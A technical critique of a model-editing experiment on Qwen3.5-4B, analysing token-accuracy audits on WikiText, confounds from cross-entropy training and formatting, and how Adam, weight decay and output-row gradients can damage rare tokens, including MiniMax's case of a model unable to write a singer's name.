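An edit could lower the accuracy of two bands without changing any predictions. Suppose a low band has 10 positions with 3 right, and a high band has 10 with 5 right. An edit widens the margins at five positions in the low band, two of them right, which moves those five to the high band. The low band now has 1 right out of 5, or 20 per cent instead of 30. The high band has 7 right out of 15, or 47 per cent instead of 50.

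Each band holds different positions before and after the edit, so the table doesn't support two conclusions that Brett draws from the third band. Brett takes its fall from 46.6 to 37.5 per cent as a sign that margin maximisation degrades predictions, and its unchanged 46.6 per cent after Fisher at λ = 0.3 as a sign that Fisher moves positions cleanly. To find out which predictions got worse, an audit would have to assign each position to a band by its original margin and keep it there. The table does show how far to trust a margin of a given size, and after margin maximisation, a margin between 1 and 2 was a weaker sign that the model was right.

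### Did wider margins cause the gain in accuracy?

Cross-entropy had full weight in all nine runs, and Brett did not include a run with λ = 0, which would have shown what 200 steps of ordinary training do by themselves. Brett argues that the series of runs makes up for this, because if cross-entropy had widened the margins, the effect would be the same at every λ. Instead, the median margin rose steadily with λ, and the two objectives did different amounts of damage.

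This argument is good for margins, at least for the part of the widening that grows with λ. Raising λ from 0.15 to 0.6 made the Fisher term four times as strong and roughly doubled the widening of the median margin, from 0.14 to 0.29, but net corrections rose only from 10,878 to 10,971. By Brett's criterion, the accuracy gain may therefore come mostly from cross-entropy, because it hardly depends on λ.

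The two objectives are identical at λ = 0, so both series of runs must start from the same point. Extending a straight line through the two runs with the lowest λ in each series gives a median margin of about 1.13 at that point, compared with 1.03 for the original model, and between 16,100 and 16,300 fixes. These estimates are crude because each line uses only two points, and the real curves could bend sharply below λ = 0.1. But the estimates agree closely, and they suggest that ordinary training produced nearly all of the accuracy gain and about a third of the margin gain at Fisher λ = 0.6.

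Brett's alternative explanation for the steady number of fixes is that only about 16,300 wrong predictions lie close enough to a better token's region for a geometric change to correct them, and the rest are wrong because the model lacks the knowledge. However, cross-entropy pushes predictions towards the actual next token, while neither added term uses that token, so it isn't clear why the added terms should move so many predictions towards the right answer rather than away from it.

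Brief training on a text can improve a model's predictions of it even without a margin term. In *Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models*, Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues (2019) trained a model for one cross-entropy step on each stretch of text after scoring it. Perplexity on the WikiText-103 test set fell from 18.1 to 16.4. *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that minimising perplexity on unlabelled test text improved performance on specialised subjects by at least 20 per cent.

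WikiText also has unusual formatting that a model could pick up quickly. In *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models*, Merity, Xiong and colleagues (2016) describe splitting numbers when they built the collection, so that 8,600 became "8 @,@ 600". A sample in Salesforce's *The WikiText Long Term Dependency Language Modeling Dataset* has "one @-@ dollar", spaces before commas and full stops, and headings between equals signs. Brett's sequences average only about 104 tokens, so the original model has little context for working out these conventions. With training, the model could learn them once and apply them throughout the collection. This would fit both the flat LAMBADA score and Brett's finding that punctuation, symbols and spaces account for most of the net corrections.

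Memorising the training sequences can't explain all the fixes. If the 200 sequences were of average length, they contained about 21,000 positions, and the original model was wrong at roughly 11,000 of them. Even if a run had fixed every one, more than 5,000 of the 16,327 fixes would be in sequences the model did not train on. What the model learned therefore carried over to other parts of the collection, as learning a format would.

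The best evidence against this explanation comes from *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (Saka, 2026), which tested Qwen3.5-4B itself. Saka updated the model with one cross-entropy gradient step after every 128 tokens of a book. Its loss fell by only 0.012 nats, or 0.5 per cent, and at a higher learning rate the loss rose on all 12 books tested. The older Qwen3-4B's loss fell by 0.227 nats, or 8 per cent. Saka argues that a gradient step adds little to Qwen3.5-4B because most of its layers already keep an internal state that adapts to the document.

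That makes a large gain from ordinary training more surprising, but the two experiments differ in important ways. Saka changed one matrix per layer in the last quarter of the layers, used a simpler optimiser and restored the original weights for each new book. The model also had the previous 2,048 tokens as context, which is enough to pick up a book's style. Brett changed every weight, let the changes build up over 200 steps, and measured the result on much shorter sequences with odd formatting. Saka also found that repeated training on written facts taught a larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, their layout more reliably than their content. The model recalled 78 per cent of the facts when a rephrased question kept the training layout, but only 30 per cent when the question came in chat format.

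Brett defends measuring on the optimisation text because the aim was to show that a short intervention can reshape the margins of a finished model, not that the improvement extends to new text. Separate benchmarks check for wider harm. This is a reasonable defence of the claim about margins, but it doesn't support crediting margin refinement with the rise in token accuracy, because cross-entropy trained the model on the correct answers in part of the text. The overlap may also make the damage look smaller than it would be elsewhere, since training pulled the model towards correct predictions on this kind of text and nothing comparable protected its predictions on, say, legal contracts or program code. Brett has since added an option to run the refinement terms without cross-entropy, but reports no results from it.

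All the results come from one model and one random seed. Brett argues that steady trends across several values of λ partly make up for the lack of repeated runs, since large random variation would have broken them. The margins follow a steady trend, but the number of fixes drops by about 1,400 at Fisher λ = 1.0, then rises by about 400 at λ = 2.0. With only one run at each setting, we can't tell whether the stronger Fisher term caused that drop or whether another seed would have removed it.

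## Which tokens gained and which lost in that experiment?

In the runs on the base model, every frequency group and every kind of token in Brett's audits gained more correct predictions than it lost, but the gains were very uneven. At λ = 0.6, punctuation and other formatting marks accounted for two-thirds of the net corrections, and name-like tokens for about 3 per cent. The gain on names shrank as the Fisher term got stronger, and predictions of a few very common words, such as "and" and "he", got worse. Names as a class had a net loss only in some pilot runs, where overall token accuracy still rose. Brett has no before-and-after benchmark scores for those pilots, so it is unclear whether a benchmark average would have missed the loss.

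### Gains by token frequency

Brett counted how often each token occurs in the evaluation text and sorted the 256,577 positions into five groups by the count of the actual next token. The table covers the Fisher runs, with changes in percentage points.

| Occurrences in the text | Accuracy before | Change, λ = 0.6 | Change, λ = 1.0 | Change, λ = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.3% | +1.1 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
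| 2 to 4 | 31.0% | +1.4 | +1.1 | +0.8 |
| 5 to 19 | 34.1% | +1.5 | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| 20 to 99 | 39.1% | +1.9 | +1.4 | +0.8 |
| 100 or more | 55.7% | +6.3 | +5.9 | +5.9 |

Every group of tokens gained at every setting, but the smallest gain, 0.1 points for tokens that occur only once, could easily be chance. If those tokens filled 10,000 positions, the gain would be a net increase of ten correct predictions.

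The most common tokens supplied 84.0 per cent of the net corrections at λ = 0.6, 87.5 per cent at 1.0 and 92.1 per cent at 2.0. These shares are high partly because common tokens fill more than half of the text. Brett doesn't give the size of each group, but the size of the top one can be worked out. At λ = 0.6, 84.0 per cent of the 10,971 net corrections is about 9,200, and a rise of 6.3 points yields that many only if the group holds about 146,000 positions, or 57 per cent of the text. The other two runs give almost the same answer.

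That is still a large imbalance, and it grows when we account for how many errors each group had to begin with. The original model was already better at common tokens, so they accounted for only about 48 per cent of its errors. The λ = 0.6 run removed a net 14 per cent of the errors on common tokens and 2.5 per cent of the errors on all other tokens.

As λ rose from 0.6 to 2.0, net corrections fell slightly on common tokens, from about 9,200 to 8,800, and by more than half on all other tokens, from about 1,760 to 750. Brett interprets common tokens' rising share as a sign that a stronger Fisher term shifts the benefit towards them, but their share rose only because the other tokens lost proportionally more.

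### Gains by kind of token

For the token-class audit, Brett sorted the same positions into classes by applying the spelling rules below in order. Each token belongs to the first class whose rule it matches.

| Class | Rule | Net, λ = 0.6 | Net, λ = 1.0 | Net, λ = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Only punctuation, symbols or spaces | +7,231 | +7,001 | +7,135 |
| Numeric | Digits, with marks such as commas or % | +435 | +382 | +386 |
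| Function word | On a list of 101 words such as *the*, *of* and *they*, with or without a capital | +1,208 | +979 | +982 |
| Entity-like | Two or more letters, starting with a capital | +356 | +240 | +82 |
| Content word | Any other token made only of letters | +1,708 | +1,284 | +890 |

A leftover class of mixed fragments accounts for the remaining 33 or so net corrections in each run.

As λ rose from 0.6 to 2.0, the structural share of the net gain rose from 65.9 to 75.0 per cent, while the entity-like share fell from 3.2 to 0.9 per cent. Here too, net corrections stayed roughly level in the leading class, while the total for the other classes fell from 3,740 to 2,373. Content words lost about half of their gain and entity-like tokens about three-quarters. If the formatting gain came mainly from cross-entropy, it wouldn't depend much on λ, which would fit this pattern, but Brett has no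 run at λ = 0 to confirm it.

Brett's abstract conflates the two audits. It describes the gains as concentrated in "high-frequency structural tokens" and gives a figure of 84 per cent, but that figure covers all tokens that occur at least 100 times, including ordinary words. The figure for structural tokens alone is 65.9 per cent.

The class table is harder to interpret than the frequency table because it gives no accuracies from which to work out the class sizes. Entity-like tokens' 3.2 per cent of the gain would be proportionate if they filled 3 per cent of positions, but a large shortfall if they filled 15 per cent. A rough check suggests a shortfall. Salesforce prints three paragraphs of an article about the gold dollar, which Hugging Face's page for the dataset gives as an example from the validation split. About 8 per cent of the words and punctuation marks in those paragraphs match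 the entity-like rule. That is one article out of 60, and articles about people or video games probably contain more names.

The λ = 0.6 run broke 5,356 predictions, but Brett gives only net figures for each class, so the audit doesn't show how many of those predictions were names.

### Names that the rule misses

The entity-like rule also counts some ordinary words at the start of a sentence, as the "Winter" example showed. Mikheev's *A Knowledge-free Method for Capitalized Word Disambiguation* (1999) found 2,677 capitalised words in 100 *New York Times* articles that were in positions where any word might have a capital, such as the start of a sentence or a headline. Of these, 1,851 (69 per cent) were common words.

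Brett's error rate at sentence starts should be lower than that, because "The" and "In" match the function-word list before the entity-like rule applies. But the list of articles, prepositions, pronouns, auxiliaries and conjunctions probably omits other common sentence openers, such as "However" and "Suddenly" (Mikheev 2002, *Periods, Capitalized Words, etc*). In the gold dollar article, "Silver" and "Gold" each open a sentence, so both count as entity-like. Excluding sentence starts would avoid the problem, but it would also exclude about 20 per cent of names, according to Mikheev.

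The order of the rules can also cause the opposite mistake. If the list of auxiliaries includes "may" and "will", the month "May" and the name "Will" count as function words.

Long or unusual names cause a bigger problem because tokenisers often split them. In an example from *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025), *Mandelbrot* becomes *Mand*, *el*, *bro* and *t*, whereas *France* is a single token. Under Brett's rules, *Mand* is entity-like and the other three pieces are content words. A name can miss the entity-like class entirely if its first piece is a single letter. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025) shows Phi-3.5-mini's tokeniser splitting "Ostriches" into *O*, *str*, *ich* and *es*, and a surname split that way would consist only of content words. The initial in "James B. Longacre" would also be a content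 word.

Qwen3.5-4B has an unusually large vocabulary, so it probably splits fewer names than these examples suggest, but those it does split are likely to be less familiar. The entity-like class therefore leans towards well-known names and the first pieces of obscure ones, while some of the change on obscure names is counted under content words. The fall in the content-word gain from 1,708 to 890 may include names that the entity-like figures miss.

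The missing pieces matter because predicting the first piece of a name is a different task from predicting the later ones. To predict *Mand*, the model has to work out who is named next, but after *Mand*, *el* and *bro*, it mostly has to finish the spelling. An edit could improve one kind of prediction and damage the other, and these classes would mix both results with those for ordinary nouns and verbs.

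### Common words that got worse

Brett also lists individual tokens with more breakages than fixes. The most persistent at the higher settings were "and", "he", "his", "with", "which", "it", "they" and "their". Brett calls these medium-frequency words and concludes that the failure on the base model is "not long-tail damage", meaning it doesn't fall on rare tokens.

The conclusion is consistent with the frequency table, but the label doesn't suit the eight words. The top group starts at 100 occurrences in 256,577 positions, or about one token in 2,600. All eight words are more common than that in ordinary English prose, so they almost certainly belong to the top group, whose accuracy rose by 5.9 points at both λ = 1.0 and 2.0. Most or all of them are presumably also function words, which had a net gain of more than 970 at both settings.

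Group averages in an audit can hide losses, just as the overall average can. Someone who looked only at the two audit tables would conclude that common tokens and function words had both improved, and would miss that the model had got worse at "they". Finer groups would help, because Brett's top group combines commas and pronouns, which have little in common apart from their frequency.

The eight words may be weak evidence, because Brett picked them after looking at the results for every token, and among thousands of tokens some would have more breakages than fixes by chance alone. Brett gives no flip counts for them. The words got worse at both settings, but this adds less support than it seems to, because both runs started from the same model and Brett measured them on the same text.

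Still, the list doesn't look random. Five of the eight are forms of *he*, *it* and *they*, and the other three often come where a writer could have put a comma. After "The coin was small", for example, the next token could be a comma or "and". If the edit made the model more likely to predict commas, it would get more commas right and more of these words wrong. This is a guess, and it explains "and", "with" and "which" better than it explains the pronouns. Brett could test it by listing the tokens the edited model predicted in place of each of the eight words.

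### Punctuation and WikiText's formatting

The tokens that gained most were commas, full stops, spaces, quotation marks, hyphens, "@" and "=". The last two are rare in ordinary prose but are part of WikiText's formatting.

The gold dollar article contains the phrase "gold one @-@ dollar piece". A model trained on normal text would predict a plain hyphen after "one" and get the position wrong. After a little training on WikiText, it could learn to predict "@" there. The marker probably takes more than one token, so a single hyphenated word could produce several corrections, none of which would improve the model's predictions of hyphens elsewhere. Hugging Face's page shows "@-@" in the raw version of WikiText-103 too, so this explanation doesn't depend on which version Brett used.

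Researchers who test models on WikiText have known about this problem for years. Stanford NLP's *Source code for src.corpora.detokenization* contains a function that restores roughly normal formatting before evaluation. It turns "@-@" into a hyphen, joins up equals signs, and removes stray spaces before commas and full stops, just inside quotation marks and at line breaks. These repairs cover every kind of token on Brett's list of top gains.

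Radford and colleagues used reversible converters of this sort in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the 2019 paper that introduced GPT-2. The model had learned from ordinary web pages, while many of the test collections contained what the paper calls "disconnected punctuation". Undoing the formatting improved GPT-2's perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points without any training. For scale, the largest GPT-2 model had a perplexity of 17.5 on WikiText-103 with the converter. The paper describes the conversion as "a simple form of domain adaptation", and Brett's runs may have done the same thing by changing the model instead of the text.

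Formatting probably explains only part of the structural gain, because the model could also have learned where Wikipedia's writers tend to put commas. But the overall accuracy gain depends heavily on structural tokens. At λ = 0.6, they contributed 2.8 points of the 4.3-point rise in token accuracy, and other tokens contributed 1.5. At λ = 2.0, other tokens contributed only 0.9 points.

The formatting gain might be a regression on other text, because a model that has learned to expect a space before every comma should do slightly worse on text without those spaces. Brett's audits can't detect this because they use only WikiText, and the six benchmarks would probably miss it because none of them scores punctuation. Scoring the same articles again in normal formatting would show how much of the gain remains and whether any of it becomes a loss.

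### Runs in which names lost

Brett also tried the Fisher objective on a fine-tuned version of Qwen3.5-4B that follows instructions. Token accuracy rose from 45.4 to 48.1 per cent, and structural tokens accounted for 58.8 per cent of the net gain, but entity-like tokens had a net loss of 219.

In separate pilots, Brett tried to make the objective selective enough to clean up common tokens without harming valuable rarer ones. On the base model, though, entity-like tokens had a small net loss in these "targeted" runs, and the most common tokens supplied 94 to 95 per cent of the net gain, compared with 84 per cent in the ordinary λ = 0.6 run.

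The table compares these runs. The last two columns are calculated from Brett's figures, on the assumption that all the runs used the same 256,577 positions.

| Run | Accuracy change (points) | Flip ratio | Entity-like net | Flips in the whole text | Entity-like flips needed for chance to explain the net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, λ = 0.6 | +4.28 | 3.05 | +356 | 21,700 | 33,000 |
| Targeted base, fix03 | +2.02 | 1.94 | −61 | 16,200 | 970 |
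| Targeted base, fix06 | +1.95 | 1.86 | −105 | 16,600 | 2,900 |
| Targeted instruct, fix03 | +2.58 | 1.68 | −98 | 26,100 | 2,500 |
| Targeted instruct v2, fix03 | +2.63 | 1.74 | −219 | 25,000 | 12,500 |

The final column shows how many flips it would take to make the net change statistically insignificant. Brett doesn't give the number of entity-like flips, so we can't calculate z. If that number is n, a net loss of 61 has a z of 61/√n, which falls below 1.96, the threshold for a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, once n exceeds about 970. That would be only 6 per cent of the flips in that run, and names could easily account for more, so the loss of 61 is probably indistinguishable from zero.

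The loss of 219 is much harder to attribute to chance, which could explain it only if names had more than about 12,500 flips, half of all the flips in the text. If names had 10 per cent of the flips in each run, z would be about 4.4 for the loss of 219, 2.6 for the loss of 105, 1.9 for the loss of 98 and 1.5 for the loss of 61.

These values are somewhat too high because flips in running text aren't independent. WikiText's validation articles average about 3,600 words, and an article tends to repeat the same names. If the edit made the model worse at predicting "Longacre", a single article could add many losses. The net loss of 219 names averages fewer than four per article, so a few articles could account for most of it. Even so, the loss would have to be very concentrated to be meaningless.

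The fine-tuned sample and the last row of the table appear to be the same run. Both show an accuracy gain of 2.63 points, a flip ratio of 1.74, a net of −219 for entity-like tokens, and 85.0 per cent of the net gain coming from the most common tokens. The paper therefore has one strong case of names getting worse, reported twice.

Brett contrasts this case with the ordinary base run and suggests that fine-tuning may make the trade-off harsher. If the fine-tuned run was also targeted, those two runs differ in both fine-tuning and targeting. The two runs labelled fix03 without "v2" are a closer comparison, assuming that the shared label means the same settings. The fine-tuned model had a lower flip ratio there, 1.68 against 1.94, but its net loss on names was only 37 larger, which is well within chance. Both targeted base runs had a net loss on names without any fine-tuning, so targeting could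 be the main cause.

The strong case shows that overall token accuracy can rise by more than two points while names get worse, but it doesn't show the same for benchmark averages. The fine-tuned model averaged 63.2 per cent on six benchmarks after the run, but Brett didn't keep comparable scores from before it. The original Qwen3.5-4B-Base also averaged 63.2, but it is a different model, so the match doesn't show that nothing changed. Brett reports no benchmark scores for the targeted runs on the base model. Benchmarks are known to have stayed flat only in the ordinary runs on that model, where no class had a net loss.

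The evidence strongly supports Brett's conclusion that benchmark means can stay flat while the benefit becomes less even. The stronger claim that the means can stay flat while a whole class of tokens gets worse is untested, because no run has both a net loss on a class and benchmark scores from before and after the edit.

### Attempts to protect tokens

Brett tried two ways of limiting the damage, both on a much smaller model with 264 million parameters. One is a term that protects average margins. The other is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which discourages training from moving the weights that matter most to what the model already does. It adds a penalty to the loss:

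penalty = (strength/2) × the sum over weights i of F_i(θ_i − θ_i*)².

Here θ_i is the current weight, θ_i* is its value before the edit, and F_i estimates how sensitive the model's original predictions are to that weight. A higher strength should keep the edited model closer to the original.

| Pilot | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Flip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin protection, 50 steps | 255 | 88 | 2.90 |
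| Margin protection, 200 steps | 336 | 138 | 2.43 |
| The same with EWC, strength 1 | 331 | 137 | 2.42 |
| The same with EWC, strength 10,000 | 336 | 138 | 2.43 |

Breakages made up 26 per cent of flips in the 50-step run and 29 per cent in the 200-step run. Brett suggests that shorter runs may be somewhat safer, but the counts are small and chance could easily produce this difference.

Brett also finds no clear benefit from EWC, but the last row casts doubt on this test of the method. A penalty 10,000 times as strong should have held the weights much closer to their original values and prevented many of the flips, good and bad. Instead, the run with that penalty has exactly the same counts as the run without EWC, while the run at strength 1 differs slightly. The penalty probably had almost no effect at either strength, perhaps because the estimates of F_i were tiny or the code had a mistake.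 If so, EWC might still work when set up properly.

The table also has no run without margin protection, so it can't show whether that term prevented any damage. Brett reports only totals for these pilots, not results by token class. A method could reduce the damage to names and increase the damage to commas, which is the trade Brett wanted, without changing the totals.

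## How can an update damage tokens that hardly appear in its training text?

At every position in a training text, cross-entropy training raises the score of the token that comes next and lowers the scores of all the others, so a token that never comes next has its score lowered every time. Under plain gradient descent these decreases are usually too small to matter, but the optimisers that developers use can make them much larger. In the best-documented case, after broad fine-tuning, a model from the Chinese developer MiniMax could no longer name a singer when asked who led his band, though it retained information about him. The same kind of damage is plausible but unproven for a 200-step run or a single-fact edit.

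### What one position does to every output row

If t is the token that comes next, the loss is −ln p_t. Substituting the softmax formula gives

L = −l_t + ln(e^(l_1) + … + e^(l_V)).

The gradient is the rate at which the loss rises as a logit rises. For token i, the second term contributes e^(l_i) divided by the whole sum, which is p_i. The first term contributes −1 if i is the next token and nothing otherwise. Since l_i = w_i · h, the gradient on the output row w_i is

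- (p_i − 1)h if i is the token that comes next
- p_i h if it is any other token.

*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) derives the same result. Training moves each row against its gradient, so the correct token's row moves towards the hidden state and every other row moves away from it.

The invented three-token model from earlier illustrates how large the changes from an update can be. After "The capital of Latvia is", its hidden state is (2, 1), and the training text continues with "Riga". The update is one step of plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1.

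| Token | Probability | Gradient on its row | Logit before | Logit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vilnius | 0.466 | 0.466 × (2, 1) | 2.50 | 2.27 |
| Riga | 0.345 | −0.655 × (2, 1) | 2.20 | 2.53 |
| Tallinn | 0.189 | 0.189 × (2, 1) | 1.60 | 1.51 |

Lowering Tallinn's score is correct here, but the same row also scores Tallinn in sentences about Estonia. Suppose the hidden state after "The capital of Estonia is" is (0.2, 3). Tallinn then scores 0.52 higher than Riga before the step, but only 0.23 higher after it. Only 0.06 of that change comes from Tallinn's fall, and the rest comes from Riga's rise. So a token can drop in rank because training has raised a competitor's score, even if its own row has hardly changed.

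Conversely, a large change in an output row may be harmless, because adding the same vector to every output row leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

Plain gradient descent pushes each token in proportion to its probability, so it barely moves a rare name whose probability is one in ten million in most positions.

### How Adam enlarges small pushes

Adam, the optimiser behind most language models, keeps two running averages for every weight: m, the average gradient, and v, the average squared gradient. Leaving out a correction for the first few steps, it moves the weight by

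learning rate × m / (√v + ε),

where ε is a small constant, often 10^−8. Dividing by √v largely cancels the size of the gradient. The table shows how far a single weight moves in 200 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001.

| Gradient at each step | Plain gradient descent | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 every time | 0.0002 | 0.002 |
| 0.000001 every time | 0.000000002 | 0.002 |
| 0.000001, with alternating sign | 0 | about 0 |

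Under Adam, a gradient of 10^−6 moves a weight as far as a gradient of 0.1, provided its sign stays the same at every step. The constant ε limits the size of the move only when gradients are close to 10^−8 or smaller.

Measurements from real training are consistent with this explanation. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that the average v of a token's row is roughly proportional to the token's frequency, so Adam scales up the updates of rare tokens. In *Ember*, Shah (2026) reports a correlation of 0.976 between a token's frequency and the squared gradient on its row, and argues that dividing by the square root of the squared gradient makes update size roughly independent of frequency.

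Adam also responds weakly when a rare token does finally appear. The large gradient at that position inflates v at the very moment when the row should move up, then v shrinks again during the long gap that follows, so the small downward pushes count for more. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, worked out where this ends for RMSProp, which is Adam without the averaging of m. Let N be the number of steps between appearances and β₂ the share of v that carries over from one step to the next. With κ = N(1 − β₂), and N large, training settles where the token's probability, divided by its true frequency, is

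κ / (2(e^(κ/2) − 1)).

When κ = 1, the model gives the token 77 per cent of the probability it should have. This falls to 22 per cent when κ = 5 and 3 per cent when κ = 10. A lower learning rate slows the approach to these values but doesn't change them.

The formula assumes that each token appears at even intervals and that the model has only one adjustable score per token. Kar also trained a small language model on artificial data in which half of the 4,096 vocabulary entries never occurred. Adam typically gave the rarest tokens about 7 per cent of their correct probability with β₂ at 0.95, and 94 per cent with β₂ at 0.999. Plain gradient descent reached 80 per cent, which Kar attributes to unfinished training, so shortfalls smaller than that are weak evidence of an optimizer effect. It is not yet known whether the effect is measurable in large models. Kar expects it to affect only extremely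 rare tokens in pretraining, where each step covers millions of tokens, but a substantial part of the vocabulary in small-batch fine-tuning with β₂ at 0.95.

### Weight decay

Weight decay multiplies each weight by (1 − ηλ) at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay. Frequent tokens keep receiving gradients that restore their embedding rows, but rare tokens receive few, so their rows shrink with little to offset the decay.

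Pinto and colleagues showed early on that weight decay can hurt rare tokens while barely changing the average loss. They found this in OpenELM and Qwen2 models with 270 million to 3 billion parameters. The large effects came from strong decay, however. At λ = 0.1, the strength used to train the open model OLMo 2, the token-balanced loss rose only from 0.066 to 0.070 nats, and the ordinary loss from 0.051 to 0.052.

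They also offer a theoretical reason. In a simplified model where training can set every hidden state freely, a token that occurs n times among N training examples stays unlearned if

n ≤ λ_W λ_H N² (V − 1)/V,

where λ_W and λ_H are the decay strengths on the output rows and the hidden states. Doubling both strengths quadruples the number of occurrences a token needs. However, the proof requires a hidden state with at least as many numbers as the vocabulary has tokens. Real models have a few thousand numbers and often more than 100,000 tokens, so the formula is a guide to the direction of the effect and not to its size.

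*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) reports that models learn rare tokens much later than common ones, even though the average loss falls smoothly. In Kar's small model, adding weight decay to Adam helped the rarest tokens a little, raising their typical probability from 7 to about 11 per cent of the correct value. This needn't conflict with the findings of Pinto and colleagues, who measured the loss only where the rare token was the right answer. Weight decay pulls logits closer together, which can make a model predict rare tokens more often overall, but the model can still get worse in the places where those tokens are correct.

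The best evidence from large models concerns input rows, which a model uses to read each token. Many models store these separately from the output rows, in their own matrix. If a token never occurs in training, its input row gets no gradient, so weight decay keeps shrinking it. *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined 291 published model repositories. Of the 190 with separate matrices, 67 had input rows shorter than 10^−6 for tokens that ordinary text can produce, compared with a normal length of about 1. In OLMoE-1B-7B, none of the 251 tokens with such rows occurred in a sample of 364 million training tokens. Of those rows, 250 had shrunk to almost exactly the same length, about 3 × 10^−12, as the decay formula predicts.

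Across the affected models, 92 per cent of a sample of these tokens still had output rows of reasonable length. Benchmarks rarely reveal the problem, because their questions seldom contain the tokens, but further training can reveal it. When Liu and colleagues continued training Nemotron-3-Nano-4B on Telugu text, near-zero rows produced gradients so large that the standard software discarded the new gradients for the entire model on about 20 per cent of steps.

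Developers can exempt the input table from weight decay, as the OLMo 2 developers did. *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches* (Nakatsuka and Kubo, 2026) found that the exemption also lowered pretraining loss by 0.04 to 0.06 nats in small networks, but the table kept growing and the model became slower to learn a new vocabulary later.

Other models, including Qwen3.5-4B, use one matrix for both, which developers call tying. According to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 also tie theirs, while DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B don't. None of the 101 tied repositories in the survey had near-zero rows, because the output gradients reach every row at every step. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* that output gradients dominate the shared matrix early in training. In a tied model, lowering a token's score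 could therefore also damage how the model processes that token as input.

### The name a model could not write

Ma Jiaqi leads the boy band Teens in Times. Users noticed that the M2 series models could give his band and debut date but left out his name. The developer's account, *Why Can't the MiniMax LLM Say "Ma Jiaqi"?*, traces the problem to a single token for his given name, 嘉祺 (Jiaqi).

MiniMax first suspected the tokeniser. If pretraining had split the name into two characters and later training had joined them, the joined token would have had almost no training. Its probability could then have been too low for the sampling method, which drops the least likely tokens, to ever choose it. Three checks ruled this out. The token's input row had a normal length, and its nearest neighbours were the names of other celebrities. The pretrained model also completed "The leader of TNT (Teens in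 Times) is" with the right name when the prompt included similar questions about other bands, but the fine-tuned model still avoided it.

The company next suspected the fine-tuning data, which contained fewer than five samples with the token. It then compared the model's rows before and after supervised fine-tuning. The input rows had barely changed, but the output row for "Jiaqi" was among those that had changed most. Its neighbours had been mainly other Chinese names, but after fine-tuning they included fragments of meaningless text and markers the model uses to call software tools.

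The output-row gradient explains the contrast. When a token is missing from a text, its input row receives no gradient, but its output row receives p_i h at every position. This gradient may also explain the meaningless neighbours, because it pushes missing tokens away from the same hidden states, so they drift in similar directions. It explains the tool markers less well, since they were presumably common in the fine-tuning data.

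MiniMax measured how far the drift extended by calculating the cosine similarity between each output row before and after fine-tuning, where 1 means the direction hasn't changed. Of the 200,064 rows, 9,805 (4.9 per cent) fell below 0.95. The share was 29.7 per cent among Japanese tokens, compared with 3 to 5 per cent for the other languages. Common phrases from Japanese blogs made up more than 40 per cent of the tokens that had changed most.

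Users had separately complained that the M2.5 model sometimes mixed other languages into Japanese conversations. The company concluded that both faults came from the same drift, which had left Japanese output rows too close to those of other languages.

### Repairing it with repetition

To repair the damage, the company shuffled the whole vocabulary, cut it into lists of about 8,000 tokens and asked the model to repeat each list. Only about 500 such conversations, mixed into the ordinary fine-tuning data, were enough to make every token a target at least 20 times.

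| Test | Standard fine-tuning | With repetition data |
|---|---|---|
| Russian characters in answers about Japanese New Year gifts | 47 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Russian characters in answers about a shrine on Mount Fuji | 5 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Chinese characters in Korean stories | 49 of 100 | 38 of 100 |
| Qualitative checks passed | 4 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Output rows with cosine similarity below 0.95 | 9,805 | 0 |
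| Lowest cosine similarity | 0.33 | 0.97 |

The fall from 47 to 1 is far too large to be chance and is good evidence that missing tokens in the fine-tuning data caused the language mixing. The Korean result is unclear. MiniMax's page gives the baseline as 49 per cent in a table but 30 in the text beside it. A fall from 49 to 38 could be chance, and if 30 is correct, the repaired model did slightly worse. MiniMax suspects that Korean mixing has a different cause, such as training samples that combine Korean and Chinese.

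The qualitative checks probably make the repair look better than it is. The company chose many of them because the standard model was known to fail them or because the token's row had drifted badly. In three of them, the model has to repeat a word, which is close to what the repair data trained it to do. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier work showing that models generally copy rare tokens less reliably, and there are no results for the pretrained model on these three checks. The other checks are more convincing. The repaired model named the leader of Teens in Times when asked, and it used the Japanese word きちんと ("properly") where the standard model had substituted a near-synonym.

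The repair shows that coverage matters, but it doesn't prove that the output rows alone were responsible, because the extra data also trained the rest of the model. Copying the old row for "Jiaqi" into the fine-tuned model would test this directly. If the model could then produce the name, the changed row was the cause. The company instead inferred that the middle layers were fine because most other abilities had survived, but it published no benchmark table to support this. The case therefore shows serious damage to particular tokens, but not that a benchmark average stayed flat. It is also an uncertain guide to targeted edits, because the fine-tuning was meant to change the model broadly.

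### Could a short edit do the same?

Weight decay is the easiest mechanism to rule out. At a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay strength of 0.1, it shrinks a row by 0.02 per cent in 200 steps. The product of learning rate and decay strength, summed over all steps, was about 130,000 times as large in the whole training of OLMoE as in these 200 steps.

Adam's scaling is harder to rule out as a cause. If all 200 steps push each weight in a token's row in the same direction, each weight moves by 0.002. With a hidden state of 2,500 numbers, each about 1 or −1, the token's logit then falls by 0.002 × 2,500, or 5, in contexts whose hidden states are similar to those in training. That would cut the token's probability to less than 1 per cent of its former value if the other logits did not change. If the pushes vary at random, each weight moves by only about 0.00014, the effects mostly cancel, and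 the logit changes by about 0.007. Real runs must fall between these extremes, depending on how similar the hidden states are and how far the competing tokens' rows move.

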